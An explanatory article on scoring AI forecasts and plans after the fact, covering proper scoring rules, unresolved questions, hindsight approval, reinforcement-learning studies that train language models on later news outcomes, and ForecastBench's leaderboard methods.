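# Judging AI forecasts and plans after the fact: scoring rules, hindsight approval and their limits

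## How a forecast or a plan can be judged after the fact

Judging a forecast or plan after the fact means grading it once its outcome is known. Meteorologists have argued about how to do this for weather forecasts since the nineteenth century, and AI developers now use the same methods to compare and train language models. An advantage of this approach is that the judge doesn't need to be better at forecasting or planning than the system, just as someone who couldn't have predicted an election can still check who won.

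Suppose an AI system forecasts a 70% chance that a bill passes by June and also writes a plan for moving a company's software to new servers over six weekends. Nobody can grade either one yet. At most, a reader can check whether the forecast fits the system's other forecasts. If the system also gives the bill a 60% chance of passing by December, the two forecasts contradict each other, because a bill that passes by June has also passed by December. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes such consistency checks as a test that does not depend on outcomes. They are worth running, but a forecaster can pass all of them and still be badly wrong about the bill.

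By July, we know whether the bill has passed and whether the software runs on the new servers. Judging the forecast is then nearly mechanical, but judging the plan is not, because of what a scoring formula requires as input.

### Scoring a forecast

Resolution means recording the answer to a forecasting question, after which forecasts on it can be scored. A scoring rule is the formula that turns the stated probability and the actual outcome into a score. Most formulas that look reasonable let a forecaster raise her expected score by stating a probability she does not believe. A scoring rule is strictly proper if she gets the best expected score only by stating the probability she believes.

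The best-known example for yes/no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. It measures loss, so lower is better. To see that it is strictly proper, write p for the probability the forecaster really believes and q for the one she reports. By her own lights she will lose (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p, which makes her expected loss

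p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

Multiplying out gives p − 2pq + q², and this regroups as

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The report q now appears only in the squared term, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. The single best report is therefore the honest one, q = p, for any value of p.

The logarithmic score is the usual alternative. The forecaster receives log q if the answer is yes and log(1 − q) if it is no. The score is never positive, and a score closer to zero is better. Her expected score is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q), whose slope in q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q). The slope is positive below q = p and negative above it, so the logarithmic score is strictly proper too.

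Suppose the forecaster believes the bill has a 70% chance. The table gives her expected loss for four possible reports under three formulas. The logarithmic score has its sign changed to make it a loss. Absolute error is the distance between the report and the outcome.

| Report | Brier score | Logarithmic loss | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
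| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

Absolute error rewards a forecaster for claiming certainty, although it looks like the most natural measure. If she believes an event is 70% likely, her expected error is 0.30 if she reports 100% and 0.42 if she reports 70%. This happens because reporting the median of her beliefs minimizes her expected absolute error, as Wang and Yu (2026) note in their tutorial *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets*. For a yes/no event coded as 1 and 0, the median is 1 whenever yes is the more likely answer. A developer who trained a model on absolute error would be rewarding it for rounding every probability to 0 or 100%.

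The Brier and logarithmic rules are both strictly proper, so the same report is best under each, but they penalize errors differently. Someone who gives 1% to an event that then happens loses 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the logarithmic one. At 0.1% the Brier loss barely changes, while the logarithmic loss rises to 6.9, and at zero the logarithmic loss is infinite. Strict propriety only determines which report is best, so a model that has not finished learning may stop in a different place under each rule. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the same language model with each of five strictly proper rules as the reward. The Brier-trained version had the best Brier score, though only slightly (0.1648 against 0.1653 for the log-trained version), while the log-trained version had the smallest gap between stated probabilities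 and observed frequencies. Their main comparison used one training run per rule, so the ranking could change.

The term p(1 − p) in the Brier formula is a loss that remains whatever probability the forecaster reports. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and under 0.05 for an event with a 95% chance, so a forecaster who answers easy questions will look better than one who answers hard ones. For this reason, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls scores directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations.

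The other caution is that strict propriety makes honest reporting best only on average, so luck can favor a forecaster who exaggerates. Two forecasters might both believe a bill has a 70% chance of passing, but one reports 70% and the other 90%. If the bill passes, the honest forecaster loses 0.09 and the exaggerator only 0.01. If it fails, the honest forecaster loses 0.49 and the exaggerator 0.81. If 70% is the true probability, the exaggerator will score better on about seven bills in ten but lose 0.04 more per bill on average. Individual results vary so much that it takes about 84 independent questions of this kind before the expected gap reaches two standard errors.

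### Where the scoring rules came from

The Brier score began at the United States Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that forecasters were "hedging" or "playing the system", because predicting how a forecast would affect their grade was often easier than predicting the weather. He wanted a grade that would not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way. His version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the numbers used here. Ten actual rain forecasts scored 0.19 on that scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so repeating "30%" every time would have scored 0.42.

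Brier also compared stated probabilities with how often the events happened. Forecasts are now called calibrated when the two match, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. In a series of 85 forecasts, it rained on only half of the occasions when the forecaster had put the chance of rain at 80% or more.

The logarithmic score goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, whose 1952 paper *Rational Decisions* (reprinted as Good, 1992) suggested a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates and connected it with information theory. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy produced a general description of proper scoring rules in 1956. Leonard Savage built on that description in 1971, when he made scoring rules part of the foundations of subjective probability. Gneiting and Raftery (2007) reviewed scoring rules in the *Journal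 of the American Statistical Association* and gave a rigorous version of Savage's result that also covers forecasts of quantities such as temperature.

Savage's result can be seen on a graph that plots the score an honest forecaster expects against the probability she believes. For a strictly proper rule, the curve is strictly convex, meaning that it bends upwards everywhere. If she believes p but reports q, her expected score is the height at p of the straight line that touches the curve at q. That line lies below the curve everywhere except at q, so any misreport lowers her expected score. Conversely, any strictly convex curve yields a strictly proper rule. For the Brier score, with its sign changed so that higher is better, the curve is p² − p.

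### Questions that never get an answer

Everything so far assumed that the question resolves, but many do not. The organisers may find the wording ambiguous, or the source meant to settle the question may stop publishing. An annulled question is one that the organisers withdraw without an answer, leaving its forecasts unscored. Annulment changes which forecast it is best to report.

Let a be the probability that the question resolves if the true answer is yes, and b the probability that it resolves if the true answer is no. An annulled question adds nothing to the loss, so the forecaster now expects to lose

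pa(1 − q)² + (1 − p)bq².

This is the earlier formula with new weights. Dividing by the total chance of resolution, pa + (1 − p)b, turns the weights back into probabilities, and the earlier proof then gives the best report as

q = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The best report is the probability of yes given that the question resolves. It equals p only if a = b or the forecaster was already certain. The same holds for every strictly proper rule, because the argument doesn't depend on squared error.

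Suppose the organisers of a tournament ask forecasters whether each of 100 drug trials will succeed. Forty succeed, and their sponsors always report the results. Sixty fail, and sponsors abandon half of those without reporting a result, so the organisers annul 30 questions. Of the 70 that remain, 40 resolve yes. A forecaster who knows all this but cannot tell the trials apart should report 40/70, or 57%, for each. Her average loss on the resolved questions is 0.245, while a colleague who reports the true success rate of 40% has an average loss of 0.274.

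A patient deciding whether to enter one of these trials needs the 40% figure. The scored record cannot reveal the gap between 40% and 57%, because the forecaster who says 57% is perfectly calibrated on the questions that resolved. A flat penalty for annulled questions does not help, because it falls equally on every forecaster, whatever she said. Changing the question does help. If the rules count a trial as "no" when it has reported no success by a set date, all 100 questions resolve and the best report returns to 40%.

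Leaving some questions unanswered does no harm if a question's chance of being answered doesn't depend on what the answer would be. Wang and Yu describe the SCORE program, which asked hundreds of researchers how likely each of 3,000 published studies was to replicate, although only a small fraction of the studies would ever be tested. If the organisers of such a program choose the studies to test at random, then a = b, and the researchers still do best by reporting their honest estimates for all 3,000.

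The opposite extreme occurs in backtests, where researchers ask a model past questions as if the answers were still unknown. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) examined one dataset limited to questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. A question about whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036 can only resolve as yes in that window, because it can't resolve as no until 2036. Here b = 0 and the best report is 100%, even for a forecaster who knows nothing about Sudan. At least 3.8% of the dataset had resolved early in this way. In another dataset, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for anyone who knew that they had resolved by the cut-off date.

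### Why a plan has no scoring rule of its own

In the server example, the company followed the plan and finished three weeks late. It lost no data, its customers could not log in for two hours one Sunday, and its monthly server bill has fallen by a tenth. To judge whether the plan was good, someone has to decide how many hours of downtime a lower bill is worth. The forecast about the legislation required no such decision, because the probability that it would pass can be compared directly with whether it passed.

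In Wang and Yu's decision-theoretic notation, a decision problem consists of a set of actions, a set of outcomes, and a value function u(a, w) that gives the value of action a when outcome w occurs. In their example of crossing a university campus, taking a ride is worth 4 in any weather, while walking is worth 10 under a clear sky and 2 in snow. If the probability of snow is p, walking is worth 10 − 8p on average, so it is better than riding as long as p is below 3/4. Once these values are fixed, the choice can be judged by arithmetic, but knowing only that it snowed is not enough to judge it.

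The campus example also makes judging look easier than it is for a plan such as a server migration. Whether it snows doesn't depend on how anyone travels, so the value of the other choice is easy to work out afterwards. The results of a server migration depend on the plan chosen, and nobody observes what a rival plan would have produced.

Judging forecasts, like judging plans, involves value judgements, because whoever picks a scoring rule makes a judgement about which errors matter. Gneiting and Raftery discuss an older result by Mark Schervish, by which every proper rule for yes/no questions amounts to a weighting of the decisions that a user of the forecast might face. These decisions differ in how bad a false alarm is relative to a missed event. The Brier score weights all these ratios equally, and the logarithmic score gives extra weight to the lopsided ones, where one kind of mistake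 is far worse than the other. The choice of rule does not change the forecaster's best report, which is p under every strictly proper rule, whereas a change in values can change which plan is best.

### Approval before and after the results

In practice, a person or a model supplies the value by approving or disapproving, and the timing of that judgement matters a great deal. Foresight approval is a judgement of an action or plan before its results are known. Hindsight approval is a judgement made after the evaluator has seen the results, real or simulated. Simulated results are included because real ones are often slow to arrive. *RLHS* (2025), for example, introduced a training method in which evaluators grade an AI adviser after seeing a simulation of what its advice would lead to.

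Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an AI system that chooses actions by approval. The agent, Arthur, estimates how highly his overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In the essay's chess example, Arthur makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not actually be good. His decisions can be no better than the weaker player's ability allows.

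Hindsight is one way past that limit, and the essay lists it among the resources Hugh might use. A weak player can't evaluate a sacrifice on move 20, but he can see afterward who won. However, he may also approve of a blunder that the opponent failed to punish.

The essay's bridge example shows how this can go wrong even when the judge makes no mistake. Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. He also thinks that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold, which puts Hugh in the position of a judge with hindsight. Suppose Hugh gives 1 to the action that will turn out better and 0 to the other. Driving across then has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives, accepting a 1% chance of death to avoid a detour.

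Hugh has two remedies. He can rate the decision by what Arthur had reason to believe, and approve of the crossing only if Arthur knew that the bridge was safe, or he can make the ratings reflect the stakes. If Arthur loses 1 point for a needless detour and L points for a collapse, his expected loss is 0.01 × L from crossing and 0.99 from detouring, so he stays off the bridge whenever L is above 99. The essay recommends both remedies. To rate by stakes, Hugh again needs the value function, with real numbers in it. He also has to set aside the outcome he has just seen when he rates by what Arthur knew, and people are poor at that.

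### What judging afterwards requires

The proofs and examples above lean on assumptions that are easy to overlook when everything goes well. Put together, they come to six conditions.

1. An answer arrives. If some questions go unanswered, the gaps must have nothing to do with what the answers would have been.
2. The answer arrives in time for someone to use it. A score published in July cannot help a company that had to decide in March whether to rely on the forecaster, and a model cannot learn from an outcome that lies decades ahead.
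3. The report does not change the event. The proof of strict propriety holds p fixed while q varies, and that fails if a published forecast of 70% moves votes in parliament.
4. The report does not change which questions get answered. Under the Brier score an annulled question costs nothing and a resolved one nearly always costs something, so a forecaster with any say over annulments would gain by having the hard questions withdrawn.
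5. The report does not change the record of the answer. Turtel and colleagues guard against this by having a separate resolver assign each outcome from later evidence, without seeing the forecast.
6. For plans, the judge can tell quality from luck. A forecaster's luck averages out over a hundred questions, but a company moves its servers once. If the move went smoothly, the results alone will not show whether the plan included a tested way back to the old servers or whether nothing happened to break that weekend.

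## Language models trained on questions that later news answered

Training a language model on real outcomes takes thousands of questions, and even a short-range question about politics or business takes weeks to resolve. Developers avoid the wait by using events that happened after they stopped collecting the model's training text. The result of an election held last spring, for example, may be public but missing from that text, so the model can still be trained to forecast it.

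### From old news to a reward

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, turned this gap into a training method with five steps.

1. The developers pick a cutoff date and gather news articles published on or before it. They leave out any article whose date is missing or unclear.
2. Using only information from before the cutoff, they generate a yes/no question about something that later events should settle.
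3. A second language model, the resolver, reads news from after the cutoff and records whether the event happened. Training never changes the resolver, and it never sees a forecast. If it can't reach a confident answer, the developers discard the question.
4. The model in training reads the question and the old articles, reasons in writing, and ends with a probability. It does this several times for each question.
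5. A scoring rule converts each probability and the recorded answer into a reward. The training algorithm then makes the attempts that earned more than the average for that question more likely, and the others less likely.

One question in a later dataset by Turtel and colleagues is whether the Trump administration would announce a suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 1, 2026. The model receives news up to the January 15 cutoff, and the answer comes from later articles.

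The fifth step is reinforcement learning, which makes a model's outputs more likely when they earn a higher numerical reward. Nobody grades the reasoning, and the only information the model receives about what happened later is a yes or no answer to the question. A training forecast cannot influence the event because the event is already over.

### What Future-as-Label gained

Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 questions with forecast dates between July 2024 and January 2025. They used the logarithmic score as the reward and had the model make four attempts at each question. They tested it on 500 questions made in the same way and on 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. All the test forecasts were dated February 2025 or later.

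The baselines were the untrained model, the median of seven of its forecasts, and Qwen3-235B, an untrained model about seven times the size. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies across ten bins of forecasts.

| Forecaster | Brier, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier, generated questions | Calibration error, generated questions |
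|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Median of seven | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

Training cut the Brier score by 27% on Metaculus questions and by 19% on the generated questions. Asking the untrained model seven times helped little, and it slightly worsened the Brier score on the generated questions.

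Before training, however, the model did barely better on either test than answering "50%" to every question, which scores 0.25. Another useful baseline would be the score from giving every question the same probability, the share of past questions that resolved yes. Future-as-Label does not include this baseline, but the group's next study makes it possible to calculate one.

### Five rules with the same ideal answer

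In August 2026, Turtel and colleagues published a comparison of five strictly proper scoring rules. They trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on the same 7,076 questions for the same 200 steps, changing only the reward. They then tested the copies on another 965 questions. Forecast horizons ranged from 7 to 90 days.

Three of the rewards were the logarithmic, Brier and spherical scores. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(q² + (1 − q)²), where q is the reported chance of yes. The other two came from the beta family, which lets the designer choose the range of probabilities where errors are penalized most. Beta(2,8) penalizes errors most at low probabilities and Beta(8,8) around 50%.

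To see how rules with the same best report can train different forecasters, look at what happens away from that report. Suppose the true probability is p and the model says q. For all five rules, the slope of the expected score can be written as

w(q) × (p − q).

The slope is zero only at q = p, so all five rules have the same ideal answer. They differ in the weight w(q), which determines how strongly an error affects the expected score. The weight is constant for the Brier score and 1/(q(1 − q)) for the logarithmic score, which therefore corrects errors near 0 and 100% much more strongly. Under Beta(8,8), a forecast of 10% that should be 3% produces almost no correction. Such differences can still show in a model trained for only 200 steps.

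The second column below gives each rule's weight at 10% divided by its weight at 50%. Ranking is the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't. Output length is in tokens, the word fragments a model writes.

| Reward | Weight at 10% relative to 50% | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranking | Output length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
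| Logarithmic | 2.8 | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 1 | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.5 | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 12 | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.0008 | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

The two rules that weight low probabilities most heavily gave the best calibration, and Beta(8,8) gave the worst by a wide margin. This fits the slopes, since only 27% of the training questions resolved yes, so many good forecasts are low. But five training runs are too few to establish the pattern.

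As a baseline, a forecaster who always gave the yes rate of 27% would score 0.204 on the test questions. The untrained model beat that by 0.018 and the Brier-trained model by 0.039, so training roughly doubled the model's advantage over a constant guess.

Much of the improvement came from correcting the general level of the forecasts. A statistical model was used to split the gain into less bias (forecasts too high or too low overall), more information (better separation of events that happen from events that don't) and less noise (less random variation). For the Brier-trained model, the estimated gain was about 10% of the original Brier score, with nearly six percentage points from less bias and under four from more information. Scores in the ranking column also rose only slightly. The model got somewhat better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, but it seems to have gained more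 from learning that most events speculated about in the news don't happen by the deadline.

The models in the main comparison were each run once. When the logarithmic and Brier conditions were repeated three times each, the tiny difference in Brier score reversed, with the log-trained models averaging 0.1651 and the Brier-trained ones 0.1662. The log-trained models were still better calibrated on average (0.043 against 0.066), although their worst run was less well calibrated than the best Brier run. The Brier-trained models again used more information and had more noise, which suits a user who can average several forecasts. Someone who acts on a single forecast may prefer less noise.

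The copies differed in how much they wrote, and therefore in how much computation they used, as well as in their reward, which complicates the comparison. The Brier-trained model wrote more than twice as much per forecast as the log-trained one, and the Beta(8,8) model wrote seven times as much as the spherical one. The other training settings were not tuned for each rule, so a rule that did poorly here might do better with its own settings.

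### Why the size of a reward has to survive

A forecaster who exaggerates can outscore an honest one on most questions and still have a worse total, because it falls behind by more on the remaining questions than it gains on the others. Anything that evens out the size of rewards removes this protection against exaggeration, and the standard form of the training algorithm that both studies started from does this.

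The algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It takes a group of answers to one question, with rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, and gives answer i the advantage

(rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

A positive advantage makes the model more likely to give that answer in future. Subtracting the mean is harmless because it removes the same amount from every forecast's score in the group, but dividing by the standard deviation, or spread, causes problems.

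Suppose the model forecasts 40%, 60%, 70% and 90% for an event whose true probability is 70%, and the reward is the logarithmic score. The first three columns of numbers show each forecast's advantage without the division, and the last shows the average advantage with it.

| Forecast | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Average | Average after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.44 | 0.72 | −0.09 | −0.73 |
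| 60% | −0.04 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.37 | −1.07 | −0.06 | 0.39 |

Without the division, the honest forecast of 70% has the highest average and the model learns to avoid 90%, but with the division 90% has the highest average.

The reason is that the spread depends on the outcome. Write σ₁ for the spread of the rewards if the event happens and σ₀ for the spread if it doesn't. As Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, show, dividing multiplies the yes case by roughly 1/σ₁ and the no case by roughly 1/σ₀. Unanswered questions distort the best report in the same way, by giving the two answers unequal weights, and the new best report is

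(p/σ₁) / (p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀).

In the table σ₁ is 0.29 and σ₀ is 0.66, which moves the best report from 70% to 84%.

The distortion then compounds. When the forecasts in a group lie close together around some value q, the ratio of σ₁ to σ₀ is approximately (1 − q)/q under any smooth, strictly proper rule. Substituting this into the formula gives a new target whose odds are the true odds multiplied by the odds of the current forecast. A model whose forecasts cluster at the correct 70% has a target of 84%. Once its forecasts reach 84%, the target rises to 93%, then 97%, and continues towards certainty. For events less likely than not, the same process ends at zero.

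Bereket and Leskovec observed this in a simulation with 20 categories of event whose true frequencies they had set. With the division, the model learned to give the highest probability allowed (99%) to every category with a true frequency above 50%, and the lowest (1%) to every category below. Without it, the forecasts were well calibrated. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene-editing experiments and found a calibration error of 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without. Both versions got almost the same share of yes/no calls right, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

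*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in the extreme case of a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference between the rewards. The better forecast gets the same advantage whether the other was slightly worse or disastrous. Turtel and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the mean without dividing.

### AlphaBet: missing information and misreporting

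In the two studies by Turtel and colleagues, the developers choose the articles and the model only has to interpret them, whereas real forecasters also have to find their evidence. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the model GLM-4.5-Air to forecast using its own research, in a news archive that hides everything published after the forecast date. The model forecast 1,028 questions from the betting site Polymarket, each on several dates before the question closed. This produced 3,965 training tasks, because the same outcome can be used to score forecasts made three weeks and three days ahead.

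A poor forecast from such a model can come from bad research or from misjudging what the research found. Ye and colleagues separate the two by defining three probabilities: the one the whole archive supports on that date, the one the retrieved articles support, and the one the model reports. The distance between the first two is the information gap, and the distance between the last two is the reporting gap. If no later facts leak in, the average loss compared with an ideal forecaster equals the sum of the two gaps.

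For example, suppose the retrieved articles fit two equally common situations. The full archive would support a probability of 80% in one and 40% in the other, so the articles alone support 60%. The model forecasts 75%. Under the Brier score, the information gap is 0.2² = 0.04 and the reporting gap is 0.15² = 0.0225. The total is 0.0625, which is also the average squared distance between 75% and the two archive-based probabilities. Better research would remove the information gap but not the reporting gap.

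Training reduced the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on 230 later Polymarket events. These scores use Brier's original scale of 0 to 2, on which giving every answer equal probability would have scored 0.771. The top choice was correct 50.5% of the time after training, up from 41.6%.

Nobody can observe what the full archive supports, so nobody can measure the gaps directly. The researchers instead compared changes in the gaps. They saved the articles that the model retrieved before and after training, and gave both sets to several models without search tools.

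| Model making the forecast | Articles found before training | Articles found after training | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

Better articles improved the forecasts by about 0.015, and better reporting improved them by about 0.06. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Terra, which had no part in the training, also forecast slightly better from the newer set of articles, so the research did improve, but only a little. The trained model was also 0.035 better when it saw no articles. More than half of the reporting gain may therefore come from better default guesses, much like the correction of bias in the five-rule study.

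The same team used questions with several possible answers to test dividing by the spread. With a logarithmic reward, the division worsened the final Brier score from 0.687 to 0.779 and had no significant effect on accuracy. Their proof for such questions is more general than the yes/no result. It shows that the target shifts whenever the spreads differ between answers, but the shift can also flatten the forecast or move probability from one answer to another.

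A version of AlphaBet that carried notes from one forecast date to the next did no better (0.630). The likely reason, according to the paper, is that each forecast was rewarded only for its own accuracy, so the model received no reward for writing a note on Monday that improved Friday's forecast.

### Independent attempts

Future-as-Label has four authors, all of whom work at Lightning Rod Labs, a company that sells this kind of training. The rule comparison has five, three of whom work there, and it used questions produced by the company's proprietary software. The company has published the data and trained model from Future-as-Label, so outsiders can check the work, but results from other groups carry more weight.

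AlphaBet, from Georgia Tech and Amazon, is one such result. Another comes from Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) at German research institutes. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, they trained models on about 52,000 questions that call for a name or a place, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. They avoided yes/no questions because bad reasoning still gets those right half the time. Their 8-billion-parameter model, OpenForecaster, matched much larger commercial models at forecasting events from May to August 2025.

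When Ye and colleagues applied the OpenForecaster recipe to GLM-4.5-Air, the Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on the FutureX benchmark but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on the Polymarket events. OpenForecaster may have been at a disadvantage in this test because it gives one answer with a confidence level, so Ye and colleagues had to spread the remaining probability evenly over the other options.

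In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on resolved questions from Metaculus and another site, Manifold, but they settled on answering 50% to everything. Levy blamed the randomness of single outcomes. In a simulation, he took arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75 and replaced each answer with either 100 or 0, using the original answer as the percentage chance of getting 100. A small model trained on these random replacements usually did worse at recovering the original answers than one rewarded only for correct formatting. Training on Polymarket prices instead of outcomes worked much better, but a model trained that way learns to copy the market.

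In a note added in October 2026, Levy wrote that he had divided rewards by their spread without knowing how this affects calibration, and that this choice weakens his results on outcomes. The division may not explain the failure, though, because it should push forecasts towards 0% and 100%, and his models' forecasts moved to 50%. Small models and noisy feedback remain a plausible cause. Successes elsewhere show that outcomes can be enough, but perhaps only with larger models or more questions.

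### Leaks, discarded questions and short horizons

A backdated question is a fair test only if nothing from after the cutoff reaches the model. Search engines can leak later information because publishers update old articles and later events affect which pages rank highly. Chandak and colleagues therefore use fixed monthly snapshots of the news and stop retrieval a month before each question resolves. A question's wording can also reveal the answer. Chandak and colleagues generate questions from articles that already report the outcome, so they use a second model to rewrite any wording that hints at the answer. When they left the hints in, training made the forecasting model worse, possibly because it had learned to look for clues that real questions don't contain. Future-as-Label reduces this risk by generating each question from information available before the cutoff.

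The hardest leak to rule out is the model's own memory. Turtel and colleagues state that all their training events resolved after Qwen3's knowledge cutoff. But Chandak and colleagues point out that Qwen3 has no official cutoff date, and that its models give inconsistent answers when asked about it. They treat only events after its release in April 2025 as safely unknown, but the Future-as-Label tests begin in February. The untrained model's score of nearly 0.25 suggests that it didn't simply remember the answers, though it may have had partial knowledge that training taught it to use.

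A less obvious problem is that unclear questions are discarded. In the OpenForecaster project, 60% of nearly 745,000 candidate questions failed the validity check, most often because the source article didn't clearly settle the answer. Further filters, including one that kept a single question per article, left 7% of the original candidates. A model trained on the remaining questions never learns from cases such as a ceasefire that both sides describe differently or a merger that stalls without an announcement, although users may well ask about them.

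Discarding unclear questions can bias the forecasts on clear ones, as with the abandoned drug trials. Newspapers are more likely to report that a treaty was signed than that it wasn't, so the resolver may discard questions more often when the true answer is no. Training on the rest would then push forecasts upwards. The Metaculus results offer some reassurance, because people outside the project wrote those questions.

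The forecast horizons are also short, ranging from days to several weeks in Future-as-Label, reaching at most 90 days in the five-rule study, and having a median of 8 days in AlphaBet's training tasks. Each event must happen after the model's knowledge ends and before today, so the horizon can't be longer than the gap between those dates. Each new model with a later cutoff also makes part of the existing question set unusable. Chandak and colleagues found that training made a model's long-term forecasts more consistent with one another, but consistent forecasts can all be wrong.

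One alternative is to train on questions that are still open. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes FutureWorld, a system in which the model researches an unresolved question and receives its reward when the answer is known. The answer can't leak to the model beforehand because it doesn't exist yet, but developers must again wait for it.

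## ForecastBench: ranking AI forecasters while many questions are still open

Researchers who compare forecasters on open questions also have trouble with waiting for answers, because they have to publish a ranking before many of the answers exist. The Forecasting Research Institute has faced this problem since it launched ForecastBench, a public leaderboard of AI forecasters, in 2024. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) described a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions about future events. For comparison, they also collected forecasts on 200 questions from the general public and from superforecasters, people who were among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments.

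### Where the questions come from

Each round now has 500 questions, half of them dataset questions and half market questions. Software writes the dataset questions by filling templates from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. The market questions come from four platforms where people forecast or bet on events: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One market question was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Forecasters in the main competition see the platform's own probability for each market question. Here "market price" means that probability, even on platforms without betting.

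Questions about data series resolve quickly, so a new system can appear on a preliminary leaderboard once at least 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, usually about ten days after it enters. The main leaderboard adds the market questions and requires a 50-day wait. Many questions about politics or war take longer than that to resolve. In *The Copier Line* (2026), an analysis of the benchmark's public code and data, Dominus found that only 57 of the 90 market questions given to superforecasters in July 2024 had resolved by August 2026.

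### Adjusting for difficulty

Systems that enter in different months answer different questions, so their plain Brier scores are not comparable. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* introduced a difficulty-adjusted Brier score to deal with this. On the main leaderboard, the difficulty of a market question is the Brier score of the price itself. Write q for the forecast, m for the price on the day forecasts were due, and o for the outcome (1 or 0). The adjusted score is

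(q − o)² − (m − o)².

A negative score means that the forecaster did better than the price. If the true probability is p, the score comes on average to

(q − p)² − (m − p)².

The unavoidable loss p(1 − p) cancels out, so forecasters are no longer penalized for getting questions with probabilities near 50%. The best report is still p, because the forecaster's report doesn't affect m. A forecaster who submits the price m scores zero on every question.

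The second term remains, however, and it is larger when the price is poor, so a forecaster who happens to face badly priced questions has more to gain. Dominus found that the average forecaster's score relative to the price was 0.035 better on the questions where the price was least certain than on those where it was nearly certain. Among the strongest forecasters, the difference was only 0.013, and correcting for it barely changed the superforecasters' score.

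For display, the Forecasting Research Institute converts these scores to a scale from 0 to 100. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define this Brier Index as (1 − √Brier score) × 100, which gives 50 to a forecaster who always answers 50%. A reader pointed out that on a single question the index amounts to absolute error, which rewards false certainty. The institute accepted that the index isn't strictly proper but said this doesn't affect the ranking. It averages the squared errors before taking the root, so a lower average still gives a higher index.

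### Scoring a question that is still open

ForecastBench (2025) scored each forecast on a market question against the crowd's current probability until the question resolved, and against the true answer after that.

Suppose the market price on whether a government will fall by the end of the year is 30% when forecasts are due. One forecaster, who has read the coalition agreement closely, says 80%. Another copies the price. The table shows how their scores would change if the price stayed at 30% for a while, rose to 45%, and the question then resolved yes.

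| Scored against | Loss of the 80% forecaster | Loss of the copier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 30% | 0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Price of 45% | 0.12 | 0.02 | +0.10 |
| Final answer, yes | 0.04 | 0.49 | −0.45 |

The better-informed forecaster trails until the government falls. If the leaderboard comes out before then, it ranks her below someone who did no work.

Scoring an open question this way measures how well a forecaster predicts the price on the scoring date. A company that wants a good rank on day 50 therefore has reason to move its forecasts towards the crowd. Let r be the chance that the question has resolved by that day, whichever way it goes. The best report is then r times the probability the company actually believes, plus (1 − r) times the price it expects. If the chance of resolution is one in five, and the company believes 80% but expects a price of 30%, the best report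 is 40%.

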